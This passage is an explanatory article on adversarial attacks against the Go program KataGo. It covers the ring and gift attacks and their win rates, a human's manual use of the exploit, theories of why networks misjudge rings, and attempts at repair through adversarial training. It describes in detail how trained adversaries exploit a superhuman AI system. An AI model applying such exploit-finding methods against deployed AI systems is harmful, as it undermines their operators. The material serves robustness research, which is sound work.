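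KataGo's estimate usually stays above 99 per cent for most of such a game, then collapses shortly before the capture, often only one move before. In another game, against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the estimate went from 91 per cent at move 248 to below 1 per cent at move 250, above 99 per cent at move 254, below 1 per cent at move 266 and 99 per cent at move 268. The adversary captured the ring at move 273. The network's mistake probably comes from counting some of a ring's liberties more than once.

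The adversary used 600 visits per move in all the matches below, which it played against KataGo without the patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Against the patched KataGo, it won all 1,048 games without search and 95.7 per cent at 4,096 visits. The last two rows of the table are less precise because they come from only 50 games each. A 72 per cent win rate in 50 games is compatible with a true rate of roughly 58 to 83 per cent, so the drop from 82 to 72 per cent could be chance, but the drop from 97 per cent is too large to be chance.

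Search therefore helps KataGo, but far too slowly. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Pelrine also picked ten games that an earlier adversary had won against KataGo playing with 1,600 visits, and found the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten.

The fully trained adversary set up its captures further in advance. In games it won against KataGo with ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came an average of 8.4 moves beforehand, compared with 6.4 in the games against 1,600 visits. The researchers also took five positions from the adversary's wins against KataGo with a million visits and gave KataGo a billion visits for each. KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

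The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of search, and more search did not help. When it lost, it usually lost heavily, because it had given away most of the board to set up the ring. Pelrine studied ten games that the adversary lost. In all of them, it had got KataGo to build a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring, either at once or with correct play on the next turn, but it let KataGo save the ring. One reason was that the adversary's search modeled KataGo as playing without search, so it sometimes failed to predict a defensive move.

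Training the ring adversary took 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo, or about six years on a single V100 GPU compared with at least 43. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 per cent as much computing as KataGo, won 94 per cent of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. Most of the adversary's training compute went to KataGo's own search during the training games. The adversary played only about a million games, compared with nearly 57 million for KataGo.

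### A strong program that loses to a weak one

The researchers tested the adversaries against people to rule out the possibility that they had beaten KataGo just by being better at Go. Tony Wang, the study's other lead author and a novice at Go, beat the ring adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. According to *Human games*, also on the study's website, he beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points in both of his games. The team also put the ring adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

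When the adversary played people, it still chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo, which may have made it weaker. Wang and colleagues doubted that a better model of human players would have helped much, because the adversary also did poorly against some older versions of KataGo.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo is stronger than the best professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Mathematicians call this kind of relation non-transitive, and rock, paper, scissors is the standard example.

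Elo ratings cannot represent this, because they give each player a single number and predict results from the difference. The study's estimates put Lee Sedol about 2,070 points above GNU Go, an older program that ranks around 10 or 11 kyu on KGS, well above the adversary. KataGo with 4,096 visits is stronger than Lee, so its lead over the adversary should be more than 2,000 points. A player 2,000 points behind is expected to win about one game in 100,000, but the adversary won 973 out of 1,000.

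Some theory had suggested this would not happen at such a high level. Wang and colleagues cite Czarnecki and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that in real games such as Go, results become more transitive as players get stronger. Idealised forms of self-play also provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But KataGo's training only approximates these ideal forms, and a program that keeps beating copies of itself may never meet an opponent that exposes its mistake.

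### Other programs, and a human using the attack

The researchers then ran the same adversary, without further training, against two other strong Go programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat either program, and the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict their moves. Wu tested the networks of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, on positions with ring groups, and all three badly misjudged the positions. He thought the win rates were low mainly because the adversary had not trained against those programs.

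Pelrine's own games are stronger evidence that the weakness is general. He studied the adversary's games, then used the attack himself with no computer help while playing. *Human games* reports that he won 14 of 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available there. In the game he lost, he still captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

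He also beat JBXKata005 after giving it a nine-stone handicap, so it had nine stones on the board before his first move. A top human player would be practically certain to beat anyone with that advantage. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

He first builds a small group and gets the program to surround it, then surrounds the resulting ring from outside. He has to make the capture certain before the program detects the danger, and he needs enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game. In his game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, he had the inner group in place by move 36 and had surrounded the ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210.

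Pelrine is ranked 6 dan, much stronger than most amateurs. But in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, one member mentioned a player ranked 5 kyu, a fairly ordinary club level, who had also reported success with the attack. Others have used it by hand against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

### Who noticed the weakness first

Wang and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody had exploited either weakness before, although many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. The researchers themselves learned of the problem with ring groups only when their adversary exploited it.

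Wu, however, recalled in RobertJasiek's thread that it was "first found, in like 2020 or 2021". He didn't say who found it. He tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thought, MiniGo at the time, and they made the same mistake.

The two accounts are compatible. Wu remembered a kind of position that programs misjudge, whereas the study claims that such positions can be brought about in almost every game. Large rings rarely form in normal play, so someone who knew about the mistake could easily have thought it a mere curiosity. The study draws on Wu's knowledge for its list of known weaknesses in Go programs, and it says only that nobody knew this one could be exploited consistently.

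Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind had earlier used a similar training method to attack a Go-playing copy of AlphaZero. Their program won 90 per cent of games when the copy played without search and 65 per cent when it had 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimated that the copy played at a level between a top-300 professional and slightly above the best humans. KataGo with ten million visits plays well above that range.

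### Whether KataGo is still superhuman

After Pelrine's wins, a writer on LessWrong declared that Go had been "un-solved" and argued that people should stop calling Go programs superhuman if strong humans can beat the best of them. He thought it didn't matter that a computer had found the method, because chess players routinely prepare with computers, and a player who used a computer's discovery to beat Magnus Carlsen would get the credit for the win.

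Other users objected to the word "un-solved" because mathematicians call a game solved only when they know the result of perfect play, and nobody had ever known that for Go. The author changed the title to say that there were probably no superhuman Go programs yet.

One critic also objected to treating the result as a human victory. The adversary had used roughly a tenth as much computing to find the exploit as KataGo had used in training. The critic doubted that someone who found a flaw in Carlsen's play by querying a perfect simulation of him millions of times would really have beaten him. The author answered that a human can't memorise millions of positions, so Pelrine had to learn a general strategy and apply it to new positions, as he would with advice from a human teacher. The author also doubted that a top human player has any flaw that a generally weak opponent could exploit in this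 way.

The critic at first suspected that only KataGo had the weakness, but withdrew this after one of the researchers pointed to Pelrine's win over Leela Zero. They still disagreed about the word "superhuman", which Wang and colleagues continue to use for KataGo because they mean its strength in ordinary play. They estimate that KataGo becomes stronger than the best human at about 128 visits per move, and that at 512 visits it is more than 600 Elo points ahead of the top-ranked player.

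That estimate starts from ELF OpenGo's 20 wins in 20 games against four leading professionals and adds the rating differences between programs. It therefore assumes that results are transitive. This assumption fails against the adversary but seems to hold well enough among players who don't use the exploit. A professional who had never heard of the ring attack would almost certainly still lose to KataGo.

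The post's argument is strongest when a person can play the same program repeatedly. Wang and colleagues point out that people can adjust to a program while it stays the same. A professional who kept losing to one trap would learn to avoid it, but JBXKata005 could not learn from its first loss to Pelrine before the second.

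## Why Go networks misjudge groups that form a ring

Go networks probably misjudge ring groups because they learned a method of judging groups that works on almost every other shape, and self-play produces too few rings to correct it. Nobody has shown exactly where the calculation goes wrong. KataGo's creator, David Wu, has offered the most detailed explanation. He thinks the network counts a ring's liberties more than once. Researchers have since examined KataGo's internal calculations and trained a Go program of a different design, and their results support some parts of his explanation better than others.

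### Counting liberties around a loop

KataGo's network is convolutional. As in AlphaGo Zero, each layer combines information only from neighbouring points, so information moves one point per layer. Wu compared this to a game of telephone.

One way to count liberties under this limit is to pass a running total from stone to stone. In Wu's example, a total of three liberties reaches a stone from the east. The stone has one liberty of its own to the north, so a total of four continues west. Totals also travel in the opposite direction.

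If four connected stones in a row, A, B, C and D, each have one liberty, the total going right is 1 when it reaches B, 2 at C and 3 at D. The total going left is 1 at C, 2 at B and 3 at A. The network adds the totals that arrive at each stone to that stone's own liberty. At B this gives 1 + 2 + 1, or 4, and the other three stones also get 4. The method works for any group that branches without closing a loop, because each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route.

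If D also connects to A, the stones form a ring. (A real ring has more stones in between, but those without liberties pass the totals on unchanged.) The totals now have no end at which to stop. After one lap each total includes all four liberties, and the next lap adds them again.

| Laps | Total arriving clockwise | Total arriving anticlockwise | Count at each stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
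| 2 | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 25 |

A ring with four liberties normally loses a race against a group with six. A network that counts 17 liberties for the ring would rate it as safe and play elsewhere.

A ring around a square of four enemy stones needs at least 12 stones, so one lap takes 12 layers. The KataGo network in the attack had 40 blocks of layers, which is enough for three laps. Each layer has its own weights, though, so the network need not repeat the same addition at every step. Wu described a kind of calculation that training could easily produce, but he had not found it in the network. To count a ring's liberties correctly, the network would also have to keep track of where each liberty came from. Wu thought this would be harder to learn and would use more of the network's capacity.

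Under this explanation, small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble. A few layers are enough to cover the whole ring, and such eyes occur in almost every game.

Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that this, together with the rarity of large rings, was broadly the right explanation, even if some details were wrong. The LessWrong user who posted about Pelrine's wins had doubted that it could fully explain the failures, because KataGo solves other problems where a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supported his account, because KataGo handled those problems well but failed consistently when there was a large loop.

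He had also edited positions that KataGo misjudged, breaking the ring around the inner group with a crosscut, a crossing of black and white stones at which neither colour connects. The inner group was still surrounded, but the error consistently disappeared. In the unbroken positions, the error occurred whether most of the ring's liberties were outside or shared with the inner group.

These edits are good evidence that the loop causes the error, but weaker evidence for double counting, since any rule that fails on loops would give the same result. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo could misjudge a ring with one stone still missing, which complicates the double-counting explanation because a count that followed only solidly connected stones would stop at the gap. They suggested that the network probably treats such a shape as a ring already.

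KataGo also has a way around the one-point-per-layer limit. In Go Magic's edited podcast interview, Wu said that one of his first changes to AlphaZero's design was to let the network combine information from the whole board within a single layer, because a local decision can depend on a fight in the opposite corner. This should make KataGo less dependent on passing totals between neighbours. These layers supply averages and maxima over the board, which help the network estimate who is ahead. But those figures don't readily show which liberties belong to which group, so KataGo could still count a ring wrongly.

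Double counting alone doesn't explain the error. The inputs to KataGo's network mark every group that has only one, two or three liberties, so the network receives the correct count for a ring that is close to capture. Yet its estimate often stays above 99 per cent until one move before the capture. The network also has to determine whether the ring has eyes, because a group with two liberties can be safe if both are eyes.

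### Eyes that only look false

The stones around a one-point eye sometimes belong to two groups that meet only at that eye. The opponent can then fill all the other liberties of one group, forcing its owner to play in the eye to save it. Players call this a false eye because it does not help the groups live.

In the interview, Wu gave a rule of thumb for spotting a false eye. If the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to an eye, the eye is false; otherwise it is real. The rule works often enough to be useful, but it fails when the group forms a loop.

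The best-known exception is the two-headed dragon. In its simplest form, two groups meet at two eyes and together make a ring. Each eye looks false by the rule, but both groups touch both eyes. The opponent therefore cannot legally play in either eye, just as with a single group that has two eyes, so neither group can be captured.

People get this wrong at first too. Wu said players sometimes ask why such a group isn't dead when it looks dead. Most understand quickly once someone explains it, but a network that has learned the ordinary rule keeps applying that rule in the rare cases where it fails.

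This explains some errors on rings, but not the attack by itself, because the rule makes a living ring look dead, whereas the attack works because KataGo rates a dying ring as safe. Networks seem more likely to learn several rules for ordinary groups, more than one of which fails on loops. Wu apparently suspected both kinds of error. When he prepared ring positions for KataGo's later training, he varied the number of liberties and the number of eyes that only look false.

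### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer calculates and passes to the next. Each layer in the network they studied has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board.

They compared pairs of almost identical positions. In three pairs, moving a stone or changing the colour of one or two stones completed or broke a ring. The change did not affect who was winning, which groups would live, how many liberties they had or what the best move was. One pair came from a position built by hand, one from a game between a person and KataGo, and one from a game the adversary played.

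In layer 25, the activations for the two positions were fairly similar. In layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly at every point on the board. The same channels stood out in all three pairs, though more faintly in the one where the ring was safe. In a fourth pair, the ring was already broken in both positions, and an irrelevant change to another stone had no such effect. These channels also differed when the researchers gave the same ring position to two versions of KataGo, one of which had later trained on rings.

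The channels therefore respond to whether a loop is closed, but this doesn't show that they cause the misjudgement. When Wang and colleagues compared versions of KataGo layer by layer, they found clear differences by layers 21 and 22, before the channels in layer 26. They wrote that layer 26 "may not be the root cause" and proposed intervening on its channels as a next step. If changing the channels' values corrected KataGo's estimate, there would be much stronger evidence that they contribute to the misjudgement.

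The study also did not identify any of the numbers as liberty counts. A difference that covers the whole board looks more like part of an overall judgement than a count for one group. The error may have occurred several layers before layer 26, and layer 26 may only show the result.

In the LessWrong discussion where Wu set out his account, a researcher who had studied Leela Zero's policy network mentioned a team that had looked at a problem related to liberty counting but had not got very far. She thought a rough explanation of the ring attack would probably not be hard to find. Nobody appears to have published one since, and Wu said in the later podcast interview that people were still not entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

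### A Go program without convolutions

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all use convolutional networks, so convolution was an obvious possible cause of their trouble with rings. A transformer, the kind of network used in most language models, divides its input into pieces. In every layer, each piece can draw on information from all the others, so information can cross the board in one step. Wu wrote in the LessWrong discussion that he had no idea whether a transformer would have less trouble with rings, and that nobody he knew had tried it in Go.

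In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) replaced the convolutional part of KataGo's network with a 16-layer vision transformer, a transformer designed for images. It divided the board into squares of two by two points and used the same inputs and outputs as KataGo. The program learned only from games that transformers had played against themselves, so it could not copy the mistake from a convolutional network's games. Training took the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 graphics processor.

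With 32,768 visits per move, the program had an estimated rating of 3,863, just below the highest rating any human had reached at the time (3,877). With 65,536 visits, the estimate was 3,974. A version with that many visits played 1,000 ranked games on the KGS server and reached ninth place, though few top professionals play there. It then won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after misplaying the Flying Dagger, a complicated opening that early versions of KataGo had also played badly.

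The transformer had the same weakness as the convolutional programs. Wang and colleagues' ring adversary, with no further training, won 2.5 per cent of its games when the transformer used 512 visits. After Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further against the transformer, it won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The extra training took 409 processor days, less than the transformer's own training, but the adversary's total training used more than four times as much computing as the transformer's. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand with a ring attack, which was the easiest of the attacks he replicated for the study.

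*Vision transformer*, a page of the project's website, describes one of the adversary's wins. The adversary had set up its inner group by move 49. The transformer completed a ring around this group at move 248 and captured the inner stones at move 255. The adversary then put new stones in the same space. From move 283 the ring could no longer escape capture, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

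For a simpler test, Tseng and colleagues set up a ring on an 11 by 11 board, in a position that Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9 per cent. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the figure fell to 1.7 per cent, which was about right. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also judged the original position correctly, giving White 6.5 per cent.

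According to the website, the experiment rules out convolutional networks as the root cause. It does rule out the idea that only convolutional networks make this mistake, which was the part of Wu's account that seemed to follow most directly from how KataGo is built. But double counting could still be the cause, because a transformer could also learn to add up liberties step by step along a group, and Tseng and colleagues did not examine how theirs judged rings.

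The design of the network may still make some difference. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network in the same way, and it became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. They took this as a sign that transformers might be marginally more robust. They also mention a hybrid of the two designs, tested by another group, that did better on ring positions than a similar convolutional network but was still vulnerable.

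They left open whether a much deeper transformer would solve the problem. If sixteen layers were too few to analyse a large loop, the transformer should do much better on small boards, where loops are shorter, but it was still highly vulnerable on 13 by 13 boards. Both programs became vulnerable to the original adversary early in training and tended to become more so as their play improved.

### Too rare to matter in training

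If several kinds of network make the same mistake, the cause may be something they share, such as their training data. Wu estimated that fewer than 0.1 per cent of games contain a large ring that is not already safe for some other reason. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years, and Go commentators report it as news.

Replacing a rule that fails on rings would therefore reduce the training error very little. Suppose one game in 1,000 contains a weak ring, which is on the board for a fifth of the game, so that one position in 5,000 contains a weak ring. AlphaGo Zero's training formula uses the squared error (z − v)². If the network is certain of winning (v = 1) but loses (z = −1), the error is 4, the largest possible. Averaged over all positions, this adds 4/5,000, or 0.0008. If the average error elsewhere is about 0.5, a perfect rule for rings would reduce the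 total by less than 0.2 per cent. The numbers other than Wu's estimate are invented, and they assume that the network misjudges every weak ring as badly as possible.

Learning a more complicated rule would also take up capacity that the network could use for common positions, so it could make the network slightly worse on average.

There is some evidence that KataGo misjudged rings partly because they were rare in its training games. The adversary's network was also convolutional and much smaller than KataGo's, but its training games were full of rings. When the two played, the adversary's estimates of who would win changed more slowly and were less confident than KataGo's. Wang and colleagues suspected that the adversary sometimes misjudged rings too, but it judged them well enough to capture them in almost every game. KataGo's judgements also changed sharply within two months once a few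 tenths of a per cent of its self-play games started with rings on the board. Wu inferred that rings had been far rarer than that before.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because a network constantly meets positions it has never trained on and judges most of them well by applying what it learned from similar ones. Rarity explains why training doesn't correct a bad judgement of rings, but not why the network rates a dying ring as safe in the first place. We still need something like Wu's double counting to explain that.

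### Why self-play does not expose the mistake

Self-play makes the problem worse because both players use the same network. Suppose Black has a ring that White could capture. The network rates the ring as safe, so it gives little probability to the capturing moves, and White plays elsewhere. Black then wins, which matches the network's estimate, so training reinforces the mistake.

The program is also unlikely to build such traps on purpose. Setting up a ring can take more than 100 moves, many of them poor by ordinary standards, and the program chooses its moves as if its opponent will defend as well as it does. The adversary found the method because its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies and its training rewarded whatever beat KataGo.

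This seems to conflict with the proofs that idealised self-play ends in a strategy no opponent can exploit. These proofs cover procedures such as fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951. Each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, these averages approach a Nash equilibrium. At that equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy, so neither has a weakness the other could exploit.

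Such a procedure would expose the ring attack. If a player could be beaten by capturing its rings, the best possible reply would do that, and the player would then have to adapt. But finding a best reply means considering every possible way of playing, and Go has about 10 to the power of 172 possible positions. KataGo's training doesn't do this, so the theorems, though correct, don't apply to it. It makes small adjustments to the current network using recent games that KataGo happened to play, and if those games don't contain the attack, the network has no examples from which to learn a defense.

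After the transformer test, Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely remaining cause. They suggested that a program that only plays an equal opponent that reasons the same way may explore too little and settle on a flawed method of judging groups. They reached this explanation by elimination, but they have not ruled out every alternative. Every program they compared was also a deep neural network, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that deep learning in general could be responsible. A fairer test would train networks of the same design, some by self-play and some against many different opponents, then compare how they judge rings.

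### Why search does not rescue the program

Search averages the network's estimates, so it can correct the misjudgement only by reaching positions that the network judges correctly. When a group forms a ring, these positions often come just before the capture. The search also uses KataGo's own move probabilities for the opponent, so it rarely explores the moves that lead to them.

Even reaching the capture may not be enough. Suppose KataGo has 30 reasonable moves, of which only two would save its ring, and the network gives all of them a winning chance of 0.99. The search spends 1,000 visits on one of the moves that ignore the ring. In 20 of these it reaches positions where the ring is lost and the estimate is 0.01, while the other 980 still give 0.99. The average is then:

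(980 × 0.99 + 20 × 0.01) / 1,000 ≈ 0.97

This estimate is lower than before, so the search tries another move. But most of the other moves also do nothing about the ring, and each still has an estimate of 0.99. The search has to find the same capture again after each of them before the two saving moves look better than the rest.

Wang and colleagues tested KataGo on six positions in which the capture came only three moves after the losing move. With 5,000 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all six. With 500,000, it chose correctly in five. In the sixth, it still chose wrongly after a million visits, but found the correct move at 2.5 million. The later adversary's captures came more moves after the losing move, which is why far larger searches could fail too.

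### Whether the networks know what a group is

One interpretation is that Go networks never learned the concept of a group, only patterns that usually go with safe or dead groups. Tseng and colleagues come close to this view when they write that leading Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, a feature that amateurs easily learn.

These programs judge nearly all groups correctly, and better than any human. They could not beat professionals otherwise, since almost every move in Go depends on which groups will live. If Wu is right about the counting, their method is even exact for groups that have no loop.

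But a person who knows the definition of a liberty can apply it to a shape they have never seen. They count each empty point next to the group once and stop when they get back to where they started. They may still misread a two-headed dragon, but Wu said that people can often understand the idea after only a few examples, while networks seem to need examples of many variations. Researchers can test this difference by training a network on some rings and checking how well it judges others.

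## Attempts to repair the weakness by further training

KataGo's developers have been training the program on positions containing rings of stones since December 2022. KataGo learned to beat the adversary that had exploited it, but newly trained adversaries found other rings that it still misjudged. Tseng and colleagues later trained a KataGo network through nine rounds of attack and defence, but it also lost to new ring attacks.

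### Ring positions in KataGo's training games

Self-play hardly ever produces a large ring, so Wu wrote some positions containing one by hand, based on the adversary's strategy, and had KataGo start 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from them. If one side captures the ring, the network trains on a result that contradicts its estimate. Go players online kept finding other rings that KataGo misjudged, and the developers added those too, which raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent.

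The original adversary's win rate stayed high for several hundred million training steps, then collapsed and eventually reached zero. But Wang and colleagues had meanwhile trained the adversary further against the improved program, and this version started winning again. Tseng and colleagues did the same with later networks. The table shows the best ring adversary trained against each network. The adversary always used 600 visits.

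| KataGo network | KataGo's visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before ring training | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

KataGo was not getting worse at judging rings in general, even though the win rates rise from 2023 to 2024. Each row has a different adversary, trained for a different length of time. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the adversary that had beaten the December network to KataGo's training data. By May that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent. The researchers then trained the 2023 adversary against the May network for the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 graphics processor. The last two rows show the results.

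The adversaries differed mainly in the shapes they built. The one that beat the December network formed almost the same inner group in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspected that the extra training had left fewer shapes that KataGo misjudged. The next adversary built a larger, oblong ring. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes one of this adversary's wins against KataGo playing with 65,536 visits. The adversary had built the future inner group by move 63 and began to surround KataGo's stones in earnest around move 129. KataGo closed the ring itself at move 198, could no longer save the ring after that, and lost it at move 233.

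To a person, these attacks are all the same trick. The inner group has few liberties and no way to defend itself, so the owner of the ring can simply capture it in time. Tseng and colleagues judged that a player who knew how to beat one attack would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

Pelrine could still use ring attacks by hand, though one of them had become difficult. He needed more than 20 failed attempts before he beat the December network at 512 visits with the first shape. He succeeded by threatening to cut off a "tail" of KataGo's stones, which drew its play away from the ring at the decisive moment. The larger ring was easier and worked at 4,096 visits after only two failures.

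### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary from an early version of the original, saved before it had learned to use rings, so that it would be more likely to find a different attack. The new adversary found an attack without a ring and won 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. The researchers put the threshold for superhuman play by this network at 64 visits. They called this the gift attack because KataGo gives away two stones for nothing.

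The attack uses the superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Without such a rule, players could capture and recapture the same stones forever. In a simple case, KataGo has one stone in the middle of a row of three points, next to a weak group of the adversary's, and the other two points are empty.

1. KataGo plays on one of the empty points. It now has a group of two stones with one liberty.
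2. The adversary plays on the other empty point and captures both stones.
3. KataGo would like to play in the middle again and capture the stone that has just taken its two. But the board would then look exactly as it did before step 1, so superko forbids the move.
4. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary uses its next turn to turn the captured space into an eye. If this is the group's second eye, a dead group has come back to life.

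KataGo can escape at step 4 if it has a threat elsewhere that the adversary must answer. The threat and the answer add two stones to the board, which makes the recapture legal. The adversary therefore needs a position with few such threats.

In one game on the website, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 per cent by move 24. It offered its first gift at move 206, when it was still harmless, and kept offering more. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, so that another gift there would save the adversary's whole group. KataGo made that gift at move 344 and a similar one on the left side at move 366, which decided the game. The adversary won by 10.5 points.

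This mistake is harder to explain than the one with rings. KataGo had trained under superko, its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids, and the gift would gain nothing even if the rule did not exist. Wu found that older networks also misjudged the positions, so the ring training probably did not cause the problem.

This weakness is also much easier to fix. The attack works poorly against larger searches. Pelrine reproduced it only against KataGo without search, and his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo did not offer the gift. After Wu added gift positions to the training games, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

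### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method depends on someone writing down the right positions, and it uses only a small share of KataGo's training games because its main purpose is to make KataGo stronger. In a study published in the AAAI conference proceedings in April 2025, Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough method, which they call iterated adversarial training.

The researchers started with the June 2022 network and the original ring adversary. In each round they trained KataGo until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving. KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. Then they froze KataGo and trained the adversary to beat it. They ran nine rounds and used the ninth adversary to test the ninth defender.

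At 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against the adversary it had trained on. It could usually beat all the earlier adversaries too, probably because their games were still in its training data. But it rarely reached 100 per cent, even though these opponents otherwise play badly. With only four visits, it often still lost.

The ninth adversary won 59 per cent of its games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. It still captured rings, but these surrounded a very small, diamond-shaped inner group. Earlier adversaries had used large inner groups, or had enclosed territory themselves and let KataGo invade and close the ring there.

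The ninth adversary had learned from every earlier round, an advantage an outside attacker would not have. The researchers therefore also trained adversaries without access to the intermediate defenders. One, which started from the same early version as the gift adversary, won 81 per cent of games against the final defender at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. A second, which began its games by passing several times, won 91 per cent at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096.

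The first of these two exploited a shape called a bamboo joint, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of two points. If the opponent plays on one of the points, the owner connects through the other, so players normally treat the pairs as joined. The adversary got KataGo to build a long ring containing such joints, surrounded it, and threatened to split one of the joints. Instead of capturing one of the many adversary stones with a single liberty left, KataGo connected, as it would in almost any other game, and lost the whole ring.

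More search therefore helped the defended program considerably against the two newcomers, but much less against the ninth adversary. The researchers don't think the newcomers had found the strongest attack available to an outsider. Both had stopped improving, but the ninth adversary shows that a stronger attack existed, so the newcomers may have settled too early on a method that worked only at low visit counts.

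The defence also reduced ordinary playing strength somewhat. With 4,096 visits each, the original June 2022 network won 66 per cent of its games against the final defender. A perfect Go player would have both average and worst-case strength, but a network has a limited training budget, so training on more games with rings leaves fewer for common positions.

### The cost of attack and defence

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 V100 days, about 18 times the 282 used to train the defenders. In the second round, for example, KataGo needed 16 V100 days to learn to beat its opponent, and the adversary then needed 439 to learn to beat KataGo again.

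This helps developers defend against a known attack, but they can train against an attack only after someone has found it. An attacker needs only one variant that the developers missed, and to cover variants that nobody has used yet, the developers have to find those as well. Finding them accounted for nearly all of the cost.

A successful attack on KataGo takes far less compute than training KataGo did. The May 2024 network took an estimated 41,511 V100 GPU days to train. The adversary that beat it took 3,671, or 9 per cent of that, including the training of its predecessors. Someone who already had the 2023 adversary would have needed only the last 293 days, less than 1 per cent of KataGo's total.

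The ratio of 18 to 1 is rough. The researchers estimated that they had wasted 420 days in the fourth round by starting the adversary against opponents that were too strong. They also ended several later rounds before the adversary could win at high visits, so some defenders trained against weak attacks. With a larger budget, those rounds would have used more computing time and might have improved KataGo more.

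*Beyond the Board*, the research group's summary of the study, acknowledges that attacks on the defended programs took more computing than attacks on the undefended one. Tseng and colleagues thought that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. That depends on how many kinds of ring a network has to train on before it can evaluate the others correctly. Nine rounds were clearly too few, but that result doesn't show whether 90 would be enough.

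### Three definitions of robustness

An adversary's win rate depends on how long it trained and how much search KataGo used, so no single win rate measures how robust a program is. Tseng and colleagues proposed three definitions of robustness.

*Human robustness* compares the program with a person of ordinary skill. A hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game can hand some of the program's decisions to this person, without hints. The program fails if the person would consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. The observer chooses when to hand over a decision because a person without hindsight might not know when help was needed. All the defended programs failed, since an amateur could have captured the inner group or declined to give the gift.

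*Training-compute robustness* is the least computing needed to train an adversary that beats the program at a chosen rate while using no more computing per move than the program does. Experiments give only an upper limit, because nobody can try every method of attack. A copy of the program wins half its games against the original, so for a win rate of 50 per cent the limit starts at 100 per cent of the computing used to train the program. The attack on the May 2024 network lowers this limit to 9 per cent, even when KataGo uses 65,536 visits.

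*Inference-compute robustness* describes how quickly a program's results improve when it searches more. As a baseline, the researchers let each program play a copy of itself limited to 512 visits. The defended programs needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat this copy, so they did badly by this measure too. They did fairly well against the gift and bamboo-joint attacks. A program can therefore make a mistake at 512 visits that no competent amateur would make, yet correct it quickly with more search.

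### Remedies that nobody has tested on the ring attack

Finding attacks takes a lot of computation, so Tseng and colleagues suggested looking for methods that need less. One candidate is latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb the numbers inside a network directly instead of searching for inputs that cause a mistake. The team also called for training methods that let a network learn more from each attack, so that training on a few rings would help it handle the others. Such a method would address the problem most directly, but they did not have one.

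Another proposal, a method called PSRO, is to train a program against a growing collection of strategies instead of only its current self. Each new strategy is trained to do well against a mixture of the earlier ones, much as in fictitious play. A strategy that captures rings could then enter the collection and stay there until the others learned to counter it. DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, uses a different method that tries directly to find a strategy no opponent can exploit. Stratego has a far larger tree of possible games than Go, so size alone does not rule out such methods, but nobody knows whether they would find the ring attack with a reasonable amount of computation.

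The last suggestion is to let KataGo keep learning while people play against it. An attacker who found a winning trick could then not count on it working forever, though KataGo would still lose the first few games.

### KataGo in 2026

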